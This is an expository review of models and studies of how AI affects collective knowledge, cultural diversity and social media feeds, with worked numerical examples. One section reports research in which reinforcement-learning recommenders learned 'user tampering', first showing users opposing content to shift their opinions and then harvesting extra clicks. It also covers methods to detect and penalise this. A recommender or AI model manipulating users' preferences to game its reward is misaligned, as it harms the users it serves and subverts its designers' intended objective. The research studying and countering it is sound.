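In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary by MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, gives the example of an investor who needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from treasury bonds, and knowledge of her own case, such as how much risk she can bear. People usually learn both at once. In the model, the effort of learning produces a private signal about a person's own situation and a "thin" public signal that adds to what the community knows. If an AI agent tells the investor what to buy, she has less reason to make the effort,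 and the community loses the public signal it would have produced.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the mechanism to one equation:

next period's G = (1 − δ)G + λe.

G is the stock of general knowledge, from 0 to 1. δ is the share of it that the community loses each period, e is average effort, and λ is how much that effort adds. Effort falls as AI gets more accurate. It also falls as G falls, because facts about one's own case are worth little to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret them.

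An example with invented numbers shows how G can collapse. Let δ and λ both be 0.1, and suppose people stop making an effort once G drops below 0.5. Without AI, effort is 0.8 and G stays at 0.8. An AI good enough to cut effort to 0.6 brings G down to 0.6, where it settles. A somewhat better AI then cuts effort to 0.4, and G starts falling towards 0.4. After seven periods it drops below 0.5, people stop making an effort, and G declines towards zero. Meanwhile, users may have noticed only that the advice was getting better.

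Acemoglu and colleagues therefore conclude that welfare can be highest when AI is less accurate than it could be. The Stone Center derives a drastic policy from this, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. The paper also offers the gentler option of improving how people share and pool what they have learned. In the example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.15 would keep G at 0.6 even with effort at 0.4.

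The collapse depends on people cutting their effort sharply when AI improves, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how sharply people cut it. They also object to social media summaries claiming that the Acemoglu paper proves AI will destroy human knowledge. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its result is conditional.

Kallel and El Louadi's closest thing to field evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The drop is consistent with a loss of public signals, but equally consistent with programmers having the same discussions in private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot count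 them. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi say the central mechanism would fail if people did this systematically.

Another objection, from Robbins in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, is that each period in the model contains one cohort of identical people, with no overlap between old and young. She thinks including the older people who pass on knowledge would change the main stability results. The objection is also relevant to Peterson's model, where each new generation starts from the existing public knowledge. Both models would give less reason for alarm about a field like medicine if senior doctors kept teaching juniors things that no chatbot brings up.

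### Models that learn from people, and from each other

Two other papers from 2026 study what happens when AI learns from a population that is also learning from it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, examines systems that collect people's beliefs and feed a combined view back to them. If such a system updates too quickly, no choice of training weights improves learning across a broad range of conditions. Local systems, trained on one topic or community, improved learning in every environment the paper considers, and replacing them with a single global system made learning worse in at least one respect. A school choosing between separate AI tutors for history and chemistry and one tutor for everything might therefore ask what the single tutor trains on, although the result is a theorem and nobody has tested it in schools.

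*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) builds on Rogers' paradox, a result about social learning. Some members of a population put effort into finding things out for themselves, and others copy them with little effort. Copiers do better while they are rare, so they multiply until what they copy is so out of date that they do no better than the people who find things out. The population is then no better off on average than it was before anyone copied. The paper applies this to people who ask AI models and adds a second kind of copying, in which models learn from text that other models wrote.

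All these results would change if AI systems added knowledge of their own. One of Kallel and El Louadi's main criticisms of Acemoglu and colleagues' model is that it assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. If the AI in the example above added 0.02 to the stock each period, with effort at 0.4, G would settle at 0.6 instead of drifting below the point where people give up. A fairly small contribution would prevent the collapse, so the result depends heavily on this assumption.

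*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives examples of such contributions. An AI agent could transcribe and document oral traditions that archives have neglected, or play devil's advocate in a team that has slipped into groupthink. Documenting oral traditions would add to the public stock the kind of rare knowledge that Peterson's AI leaves out. The paper also identifies serious problems with verifying and attributing knowledge that has passed through several AI systems. Before crediting a system with adding to G, an assessor has to check that its additions are new, correct and available to people who did not ask for them.

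### What the Copenhagen study measured

Peterson's argument holds only if AI answers are narrower than what people would otherwise find. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Copenhagen, tested this on 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. It covered 155 topics: 125 historical events and public figures from 12 countries, and 30 general subjects such as nuclear weapons and free speech. Each model answered 200 differently worded prompts about each topic, once without web pages to draw on and once with them, for a total of about 1.7 million responses.

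A language model split the responses into about 70 million claims. Another program then grouped claims with the same meaning, putting two together only if each implied the other. It therefore separated a sentence crediting Claude Shannon with founding information theory from the same sentence with a "not" in it, even though the two score 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity.

Wright and colleagues scored variety with a formula that ecologists use to count species:

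D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group i. Four groups of equal size give a score of 4. If one group has 97% of the claims and three others have 1% each, the score is about 1.2, because a reader would almost always meet the same claim. A score twice as high means twice as much variety.

A larger sample includes more rare claims, so a source that was sampled more thoroughly would look more varied. Wright and colleagues corrected for this by cutting samples down until they covered a similar share of each source's claims. They compared the models with up to 40 of Google's top results for each topic. The web pages often fell short of that level of coverage, so the study understates how varied the pages are.

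| Source | Variety score |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory (estimated average) | 940 |
| The same models with web pages to consult (estimated average) | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Web search | 3,110 |

Web search was thus at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. GPT-5 was 15.7% less varied than web search, since the difference of 489 is 15.7% of 3,110. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly states that GPT-5 gives 18.7% less varied information. NDTV repeated the mistake, and TechRadar's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* gives both "almost 19%" and 18.5%.

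Larger models made less varied claims. Small models scored about 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. But they did not measure accuracy, and the score includes false claims as well as true ones, so some of the small models' lead could come from errors.

Letting a model consult web pages raised its score by about 656 points on average, and by more for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. This is probably because the researchers searched from the US and found a wider range of pages about those countries. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in local languages. The claims matched the English pages significantly better for five of eight countries, and the local pages significantly better for none.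 Someone who asks in English about a Brazilian coup is likely to get the English-language version of events.

The web only helps while it remains varied. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated a model retrieving pages it had written itself, and found that its answers converged on fewer possibilities. A detector for AI-written text would not fully solve this, because a journalist can ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then write the article herself using its list. Writers who all used Google's top results created a similar problem, but AI has made such articles much cheaper to produce.

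The Copenhagen study's findings on knowledge collapse, the central worry, are more encouraging than its headlines. In every model family except Qwen, newer versions gave more varied answers than older ones, with the largest jumps in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Isabelle Augenstein, the senior author, cited this improvement and told TechRadar that "knowledge collapse is not happening yet".

The improvement depends partly on how one measures variety. Earlier work compared whole responses for similarity and found little change. When Wright and colleagues applied that method to their own data, most of the rise over time disappeared. They consider the method too coarse, with some justification, since it can barely tell a claim from its denial. An assessor who hears that AI answers are becoming more varied should still ask which of the two measures was used.

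### From narrower answers to narrower knowledge

The Copenhagen figures allow a rough check of Peterson's assumption. By the ecologists' formula, a normal curve cut at 0.75 standard deviations, Peterson's default, has about 36% of the variety of the full curve. The average model answering from memory had about 30% of the variety of web search, so the default suits it fairly well. GPT-5 had 84%, which corresponds to a cut near two standard deviations, where Peterson found almost no effect.

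This conversion treats web search as the whole truth and assumes that claims lie along a line, which claims about the Falklands War do not. Search misses some claims, so the models' real gap is larger than these percentages suggest. Still, the conversion implies that a forecast of knowledge collapse depends heavily on which systems people will use. The study's newest model is GPT-5, from August 2025, and later models may score higher or lower.

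The results of both kinds of model also depend on people changing what they do. In Peterson's model, people stop paying for full samples, and in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, they stop making an effort. The fall in questions on Stack Overflow is some evidence of such a change in one profession. Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how much people reduce their effort in different fields as AI improves, which would give a value for the most important unknown in the economic model.

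The Copenhagen study compared what 200 prompts can extract from a model with what a reader could learn from up to 40 web pages. It did not examine anyone's knowledge. Few people read 40 pages, and someone who would have read only the first search result, or looked up nothing, may learn more from a chatbot. The comparison is more informative about a large group, whose members click on different links and so find different information.

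Kallel and El Louadi mention one laboratory study of individual users, in which most people who wrote essays with a language model could not quote from them afterwards. They consider it weak evidence because it was small and short, and it did not measure variety across a group.

A school could directly test whether using the tutor affects the variety of what pupils know. It would randomly assign classes to research a topic with either the tutor or web search. A month later, it would ask every pupil to write down what they know about the topic, without help. The researchers would pool each group's answers, sort the claims by meaning and calculate the same variety score. They would also need to mark each pupil's answers for accuracy.

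Pupils who use an AI tutor could each learn more than pupils who search the web, yet know less as a group. Suppose that ten pupils who used the tutor all remember the same eight facts, while ten who searched the web each remember five facts that nobody else does. The tutored pupils would score higher on an exam, which marks each pupil separately, but together they know only eight facts, while the pupils who searched the web know fifty.

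## Modelling changes in culture

One entry on the tutor's list was that essays from many schools would come to share one structure and the same few examples. This would be homogenisation, a fall in the variety of ideas, styles or views across a population. Models of it mostly borrow from the study of cultural evolution, which treats customs and styles roughly as biologists treat the traits of a species.

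### Variation, transmission and selection

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that people get from one another and that can affect what they do. Culture changes through three processes. Variation means that people do the same thing in different ways, as when some pupils open an essay with a question and others with a quotation. Transmission means that people learn a practice by observing others or being taught. Selection means that people take up some practices more readily than others, so those practices become more common.

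AI systems now take part in all three. Machines add variation when they find something people had not tried. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, which had trained partly by playing itself, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Language models mostly reproduce what people have written, although they can combine material from communities that never meet.

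Chatbots also transmit culture when they teach, summarise and correct. Brinkmann and colleagues mention models that help revive dying languages, but warn that a model's copy-editing could erode the culture of communities that supplied little of its training data. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) compares large models to markets and the printing press, and describes their output as a lossy version of the culture they learned from.

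Recommender systems do much of the selecting that shapes culture. One study found that the "who to follow" feature on X mainly helped accounts that were already the most popular. People also select among AI systems when they choose one chatbot over another or rate answers that developers then use for training. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) warns that these feedback loops could homogenise a culture or entrench particular norms. It proposes studying them with agent-based models, which simulate many individuals following simple rules, and with A/B tests that compare engagement with diversity.

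Each process raises a question about the tutor. Does the tutor offer essay openings that pupils would not have tried? Do pupils reuse its structure when they write alone? Do examiners give higher marks to essays that sound like it? If examiners do, the tutor's style could keep spreading even after the company changed the tutor.

### Narrowing and collapse

A small invented model, with no data behind it, shows how far variety might fall. Suppose a number describes the style of each pupil's essays, from plain to ornate. In every round the tutor offers everyone the same suggestion, and each pupil moves a share w of the way towards it:

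new style = (1 − w) × old style + w × suggestion.

Two pupils who were 10 points apart are now 10 × (1 − w) points apart. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so each round multiplies it by (1 − w)². With w = 0.3, variance falls to 0.49 of its original value after one round and to about 0.12 after three. If nothing else happens, it keeps shrinking towards zero.

Usually something else does happen. Pupils read odd books, misremember advice and get bored with what everyone else is doing. If this adds new variance t in each round, the total settles where the loss equals the gain:

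variance = t ÷ (1 − (1 − w)²).

With w = 0.3, the variance settles at t/0.51, or about 1.96t, and with w = 0.1 it settles at about 5.3t. The lower value of w could represent the period before the tutor, when pupils already copied textbooks and each other. A tutor that raised w from 0.1 to 0.3 would then cut the variance by 63%, after which it would stop falling.

Narrowing requires only a stronger pull towards a common suggestion, while collapse also requires people to stop adding anything new. An assessor cannot distinguish the two with a short trial, because variance drops in the first round either way. An assessor who predicts collapse needs a separate reason to think that t will shrink, such as examiners marking down unusual essays.

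Varying the suggestions helps only partly. If each pupil got a different suggestion, and the suggestions varied as widely as essays did before the tutor but were unrelated to the pupil's own style, variance would settle at about 2.9t. That is more than 1.96t, but well below 5.3t because mixing two unrelated styles tends to produce something near the middle.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse a more detailed model in which an author's style is a set of frequencies for words, sentence patterns and other features. If everyone adapts to the same fixed target, diversity falls to zero. It survives if authors keep preferences of their own, because each then settles at

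(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × the model's style,

where λ measures the pressure to conform.

Suppose one author prefers to use a dash in 10% of sentences and another in 30%, the chatbot never uses one, and λ is 0.5. The authors end up at 5% and 15%. If the company keeps retraining the chatbot on what these two write, the chatbot drifts to 20% and the authors end up at 15% and 25%. The gap between them is 10 points in both cases. Retraining changes the norm that authors move towards, but when the chatbot influences them all equally, retraining does not bring them any closer together than a fixed chatbot would.

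This result assumes that each author's preferred style never changes. That is reasonable for a fifty-year-old novelist, but a pupil who has written every essay with the tutor may not have formed a preference independent of the tutor's style. Thejaswi and colleagues ran their simulations on synthetic data, so nobody has yet estimated λ for real writers.

### Better stories that resemble each other

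Most later work starts from the experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. A random third of the writers worked alone, another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

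Raters judged the stories 5.4% more novel when writers could get one idea and 8.1% more novel when they could get five. They also rated the stories 3.7% and 9.0% more useful, meaning closer to something publishable. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test, while high scorers gained little.

The assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five. The unassisted stories' scores covered a range of 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. These percentages do not mean that AI made the stories about 10% more similar, because they are measured against the range and not against the similarity score itself.

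*Epitome* (2025) repeated the experiment in Chinese and reported a similar pattern, with assisted stories 9–11% more similar than the control group's. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. That larger gap is between people and a machine writing alone, a comparison that *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) identifies as a weakness of most of the research it reviews. A school that gives pupils an AI tutor needs evidence about essays that pupils write with its help.

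*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of dividing creative work between people and the model Qwen3. The tasks were to propose scientific hypotheses or write very short stories. Some people worked alone, some finished a draft by Qwen3, and some wrote a draft that Qwen3 finished. In the fourth arrangement, Qwen3 worked alone, to represent users who simply copy its answers. The researchers collected 50 answers for each of eight tasks in each arrangement, 1,600 in all.

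AI help generally raised average quality and lowered diversity. Copying saved the most effort but lost the most diversity. The two shared arrangements kept more diversity than copying, but less than people working alone. When asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one, people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a massive cloud and aliens draining the stars' energy, while all three of the model's sample answers involved dark matter.

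Nguyen and colleagues also give a formula for what happens as a share x of the population adopts the system:

D(x) = (1 − x)²D₀ + x²D₁ + 2x(1 − x)D₀₁.

Diversity, D, is the average difference between two works picked at random. D₀ is the average difference between two unaided works, D₁ between two assisted works, and D₀₁ between an unaided work and an assisted one. With the invented values D₀ = 0.6, D₁ = 0.2 and D₀₁ = 0.7, diversity is 0.60 when nobody uses the system, 0.62 when a fifth of people do, 0.55 when half do and 0.20 when everyone does.

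In this example a pilot would be falsely reassuring, because a small number of users makes the year group's work more varied even though the users' own work is similar. This can happen whenever assisted works differ more from unaided ones than unaided works differ among themselves. In the experiment diversity generally fell as adoption rose, but a school running a small trial should still measure D₁, the variety among the tutor's users, instead of the variety of the whole year group. The formula also assumes that pupils without the tutor go on writing as before, so it leaves out transmission.

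More varied help may prevent some of the loss of diversity. Nguyen and colleagues found that diversity held up better when people could work through ideas with the system and when it drew on several models or personas. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) raises the concern that extra assistants can distract people.

### From polished text to people's own language

Each of these experiments covers one task, but cultural change depends on what people carry over to the next one. The evidence on language is larger in scale, but it does not cover that carry-over either.

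Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles and political speeches, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, all now old models, rewrite thousands of human texts. Rewriting reduced variation in the complexity of the writing by 21% to 50%. If "variation" here means variance, that corresponds to a w of 0.11 to 0.29 in the small model. But these figures reflect how much the models changed a text when asked to rewrite it. A writer who rejects half the edits will end up with a smaller change, and may start the next piece in their old style.

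In the opinion paper *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026), Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue that language models pull people towards the habits of rich Western countries. Part of their evidence is a test in which GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values and morals a thousand times. Its answers varied much less than people's and were closest to those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Research cited in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that AI suggestions also push people's writing towards Western styles.

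Writing with a model can also shift people's opinions. In another experiment that Sourati and colleagues describe, people wrote with a model that researchers had set up to favour or criticise social media. Their text tended to match the model's slant, and their answers to a later survey shifted in the same direction.

Some words that chatbots favour have become more common in scientific articles and academic presentations, according to studies that Thejaswi and colleagues cite. The rise in articles may only mean that chatbots wrote more of the text. The rise in presentations is stronger evidence that people have absorbed the words, although a speaker may be reading from a script that a chatbot polished. Recordings of unscripted conversation would be better evidence.

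Languages also change without any machine. *Technohybridism* (2026) draws on the linguist Rudi Keller's account of language change as the unintended result of many people's choices, and looks for ways to separate out the part that machines cause. One simple check would be to compare how often people use the words that chatbots overuse with how often they use close synonyms that chatbots do not overuse, starting several years before chatbots appeared. If both were already rising at the same rate, chatbots explain little of the rise. A new favourite word shows influence, but it homogenises language only if it displaces the alternatives.

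Little is known about whether any of this lasts. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people's work stayed more alike after they lost access to AI, but Sourati and colleagues say that research following the same people over time is still missing. This is the most important gap for the small model, because the fall from 0.49 to 0.12 depends on each round starting where the last one ended.

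### When machines add variety

Go is the best-documented case of the opposite effect. By one measure, the quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose abruptly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Brinkmann and colleagues note that players copied the program and also began to play moves unlike both earlier human moves and AlphaGo's.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) tested whether such discoveries survive when people pass strategies on to one another. People understood and preserved strategies that a machine had found, but only when the strategies were easy enough to learn and teach and people could see that they worked. A Go player finds out within hours whether an unusual move was good, whereas a pupil who tries an unusual essay structure gets a mark from someone who may prefer the usual kind.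 Essay writing therefore has a weaker mechanism for keeping good novelties.

There is also some evidence that users can get more variety from language models by changing their prompts. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) had models write fiction from either a basic prompt or a detailed one that included an invented author's biography. For fiction meant to resemble prize-nominated novels, the detailed prompts lowered the average similarity between texts from 0.682 to 0.580. The machine's texts were more varied within a genre than the human ones, but they did not cover the same range, so a library of them would still lack some of what people write.

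### Choosing a measure of diversity

Different measures of variety can rank the same sets of works differently. Suppose 100 pupils each choose one historical example for an essay. In one year, 50 write about the French Revolution and 50 about the fall of Rome. In another, 80 write about the French Revolution and the other 20 each choose something nobody else did. The second year has more distinct examples, 21 rather than 2, but two pupils picked at random are also more likely to have chosen the same example.

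| Measure | 50 and 50 | 80 and 20 one-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 2 | 21 |
| Chance that two essays picked at random use different examples | 0.50 | 0.36 |

By the first measure, the second year is far more varied, because a rare example counts as much as a common one. The first year scores higher on the second measure, which ecologists call the Gini–Simpson index, because it reflects what a reader would usually come across. The index equals 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of essays that use example i. An assessor who fears the loss of rare forms should count the different examples, while one who fears that readers will keep meeting the same examples should use the index.

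The index treats any two examples as either the same or different. The measure that Nguyen and colleagues use allows for degrees of similarity, so an essay on the French Revolution can count as more similar to one on the Russian Revolution than to one on Rome. Its results therefore depend on the software used to score similarity, and software that compares meanings may miss a change in style. In the study of rewritten texts, 87% of rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. Measuring only the variety of meanings would probably have shown little change, even though variation in complexity fell by up to half. A measure of style can likewise miss a change in content if many writers keep their own voices but take the same plot from a chatbot.

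The comparison has to be between whole collections of texts, because a tutored essay can be richer than an untutored one and still be nearly identical to the next thirty tutored essays. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) criticises the common practice of comparing a single AI text with a single human one.

Total variance can also stay the same while differences between groups disappear. If two regions of equal size have average styles of 0 and 4, with a variance of 1 inside each, total variance is 5, of which 4 comes from the difference between the regions. If both averages then moved to 2 while the variance inside each region rose to 5, the total would still be 5, but nobody could tell from an essay where its writer grew up. An assessor worried about regional styles should report the variance within regions and the variance between them separately.

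### Whether less variety is a loss

Shared conventions, such as a standard way of laying out a bibliography, are often useful. Thejaswi and colleagues point out that they can make writing clearer and reduce errors, and Sourati and colleagues say that a standard language can protect people from prejudice against their dialect.

The same change can also help one person and hurt another. After models rewrote the texts, software was on average six percentage points less accurate at guessing the writers' personal characteristics. A job applicant may be glad that a recruiter's software can guess less about them. But the rewriting may also make it harder for a doctor to notice Alzheimer's disease, because missing small words such as "the" can be an early sign, and a chatbot would put them back.

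Doshi and Hauser's raters scored stories individually, not as a collection. Each writer had a reason to accept AI help because it improved their own story, but readers of the whole collection would be worse off if the stories were too alike. In a theoretical analysis, Thejaswi and colleagues similarly conclude that writers may conform more than is good for everyone because they do not consider the value of their distinctiveness to others.

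Convergence may also harm only some of the writers. In the example of the two regions, the averages could meet at 2, with both regions changing, or at 4, with only one region giving up its style. A diversity score would be the same in both cases, because the difference between the regions disappears. People in the region that had to give up its style would have good reason to judge the two outcomes differently. An assessor can report which regions changed only if they record where each group started.

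## Modelling social and political effects, and testing the models

Models of how AI changes knowledge and culture have rarely been tested on real people. Models of ranked social media feeds are easier to check because researchers have altered the feeds of thousands of people on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X and measured the effects.

### A feed as an agent-based model

An agent-based model of a feed has five parts:

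- State: what each simulated person carries from one round to the next, such as how often they write a jibe at the other party.
- Rules: how people act and how their state changes, for instance by copying whatever gets attention.
- Network: whose posts each person can see.
- Ranking rule: which of those posts come first.
- Outcome: the number that the researcher calculates at the end, such as the share of jibes in the average feed.

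A small invented model can reuse the jibe and the photograph of a bridge, which scored 0.56 and 0.124 under Twitter's 2023 weights. At the start, 10% of posts are jibes and the rest are photographs. Everyone can see everyone else's posts, and the ranked feed gives each post views in proportion to its score. After each round, posters shift their own mix of posts halfway towards the mix that got views.

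| Round | Jibes among posts written | Jibes in a ranked feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 33% | 23 points |
| 1 | 22% | 56% | 34 points |
| 2 | 39% | 74% | 35 points |
| 3 | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| 5 | 81% | 95% | 14 points |

Ranking alone raises the share of jibes in the feed from 10% to 33%, and the rest of the increase comes from how posters respond. A chronological feed shows posts in the proportions people write them, so if everyone had one, the share would stay at 10%.

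Simulating individuals is useful mainly because they differ. Suppose six in ten posters never write jibes, regardless of what gets views, and the other four copy as before. Jibes then level off at about 23% of posts written and 57% of posts in the ranked feed.

Early data may not show which version is right. In the version with stubborn posters, jibes rise from 10% to 11.7% of posts in the first round. They would rise by the same amount if every poster copied but moved only 7% of the way each time, but would then keep rising towards 100%. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, warn of this problem in models of financial markets, where many combinations of settings can reproduce the same known facts. They think such models are best at showing that a large-scale pattern can arise from people's interactions, without an outside shock of the same shape. To trust a model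 further, they want evidence about individual behaviour, comparisons with rival models, and tests on data and interventions that the modeller did not use to build it.

### A recommender that learns to change its users

In the invented model only the people adapt. A recommender can adapt too if its developers train it by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over weeks instead of on the next click. Such a system could raise its score by giving people what they like, or by changing what they like. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the second strategy user tampering. They draw the recommender's possible routes to a reward as a causal diagram. Designers want this one:

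recommendation → click → reward

But the diagram also contains a longer one:

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → reward

User tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can affect users' opinions and would get more reward by doing so. A recommender "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations did not affect opinions. Researchers can test for this in a simulation by training the same recommender twice, once with that influence switched off, and comparing what the two versions recommend.

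Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, who each received 30 recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Whenever the recommender showed users the opposite side, a built-in rule raised their chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to 75%.

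The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It first inferred which side a user was on, then showed mostly articles from the opposite side, and finally switched to articles from the user's own side and got the extra clicks. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, whose opinions it could not change.

A rough calculation shows how the detour can earn more clicks. Showing the strongly left-wing user 30 left-wing articles earns 12 clicks on average. If ten right-wing articles (an invented figure) were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to the 75% limit, they would earn one click and the 20 left-wing articles after them would earn 15, or 16 in total. With fewer than 19 recommendations in total, the detour would lose clicks. It therefore has no advantage in a system that scores only the reader's next response, as X's formula does.

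The simulation is good evidence that an algorithm will find such a lever if one exists, even when it gains little. The learning algorithm settled on tampering each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, although a simple policy that tried sources at random for a while and then stuck with the most successful one earned similar rewards. But the simulation is no evidence that the lever exists, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built it in, based on research in which seeing many posts from the other side made people more partisan. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment with the opposite result, in which subscribing to news outlets from the other side made people slightly less polarised.

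### Estimating a shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking whether a new recommender would shift users' preferences before anyone uses it. They first train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, so that it infers the preferences that would explain each choice. They then let the new recommender make suggestions to this model of a user, feed the simulated choices back into the model, and track how the inferred preferences change.

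Someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues choose two baselines that they consider fairly safe, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed. They then change the recommender's objective to

engagement + ν₁ × (value by initial preferences) + ν₂ × (value by random-feed preferences).

The second and third terms ask how much the user would have valued the same items with preferences that the recommender had not shaped. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much that counts, and the experiments gave all three terms equal weight. The table shows the scores of three recommenders with simulated users:

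| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by moving people towards content they would have found worthless at the start. The short-sighted one moved them in the same direction, though less far, so the drift remains even without the incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalty's effect on engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, which few companies would accept without pressure.

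They also tested how well the method works when the developer has only the learned model of users. It ranked the recommenders correctly but scored the manipulative one much too high. The model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total across the three scores at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36, and the penalised recommender's at 15.15, when the true total was 15.52. An assessor who used such a model could trust its ranking of the candidates more than its estimate of the size of the harm.

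All these users were simulated, in an environment that Carroll and colleagues had designed to reward manipulation. They acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. A random feed is a questionable stand-in for life without a recommender, because people without one would read a newspaper or talk to friends. Both baselines also penalise welcome changes, such as a user's growing interest in science.

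### Simulated users made from language models

Users in these models either click or don't, so they cannot take offence at a joke or recognise an ally from their wording. Some researchers therefore use a language model to simulate each user.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small platform with 500 such users. They based each user's profile, including age, income, religion and party, on a real respondent to a US election survey, and used GPT-4o-mini to choose the user's actions. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Each timeline had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

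The platform soon looked familiar. About 92% of follows stayed within one political camp, a tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies:

| Remedy | Follows within one camp | Concentration of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order for posts from other accounts | Not reduced | Much lower | Larger |
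| Favour posts with few reposts | No change | Lower | No change |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning ("bridging") | Down to about 87% | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide users' biographies | Little change | Little change | Little change |

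Chronological order changed attention the most. The most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203, because posts no longer gained visibility from being popular. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may have stood out more against a neutral background, which would explain why partisan users gained.

They conclude that these problems arise even without a recommendation algorithm. But their basic platform had a simple one, which filled half of each timeline with popular posts, so the chronological version is a better test of the claim. Follows still divided along party lines in that version, which supports the claim. However, inequality in followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same number) to 1 (one user has them all), so the ranking produced much of that inequality. Partisan users' advantage was also weak. The correlation of 0.11 accounts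 for about 1% of the differences in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs it was 0.01.

### How closely these users resemble people

Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other language models, so the result does not depend on GPT-4o-mini. But all three models may share the same stereotypes of a Republican or a Democrat, so their agreement is not evidence that people behave this way. Larooij and Törnberg call validation a persistent challenge and their findings a starting point.

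In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) went further and compared an intervention's simulated effect with its effect on real people. They gave 13,835 simulated users 20 feeds each, made up of 40 real Twitter posts, and tried to get them to engage with reliable news. Without intervention, the simulated users liked, shared or commented on news, or followed its source, an average of 0.03 times per feed. This rose to 0.23 when the researchers inserted two news posts into each feed, 0.35 when they attributed the two posts to celebrities, and 0.36 when they inserted four posts instead. Placing two news posts at the top of the feed raised it to 1.62.

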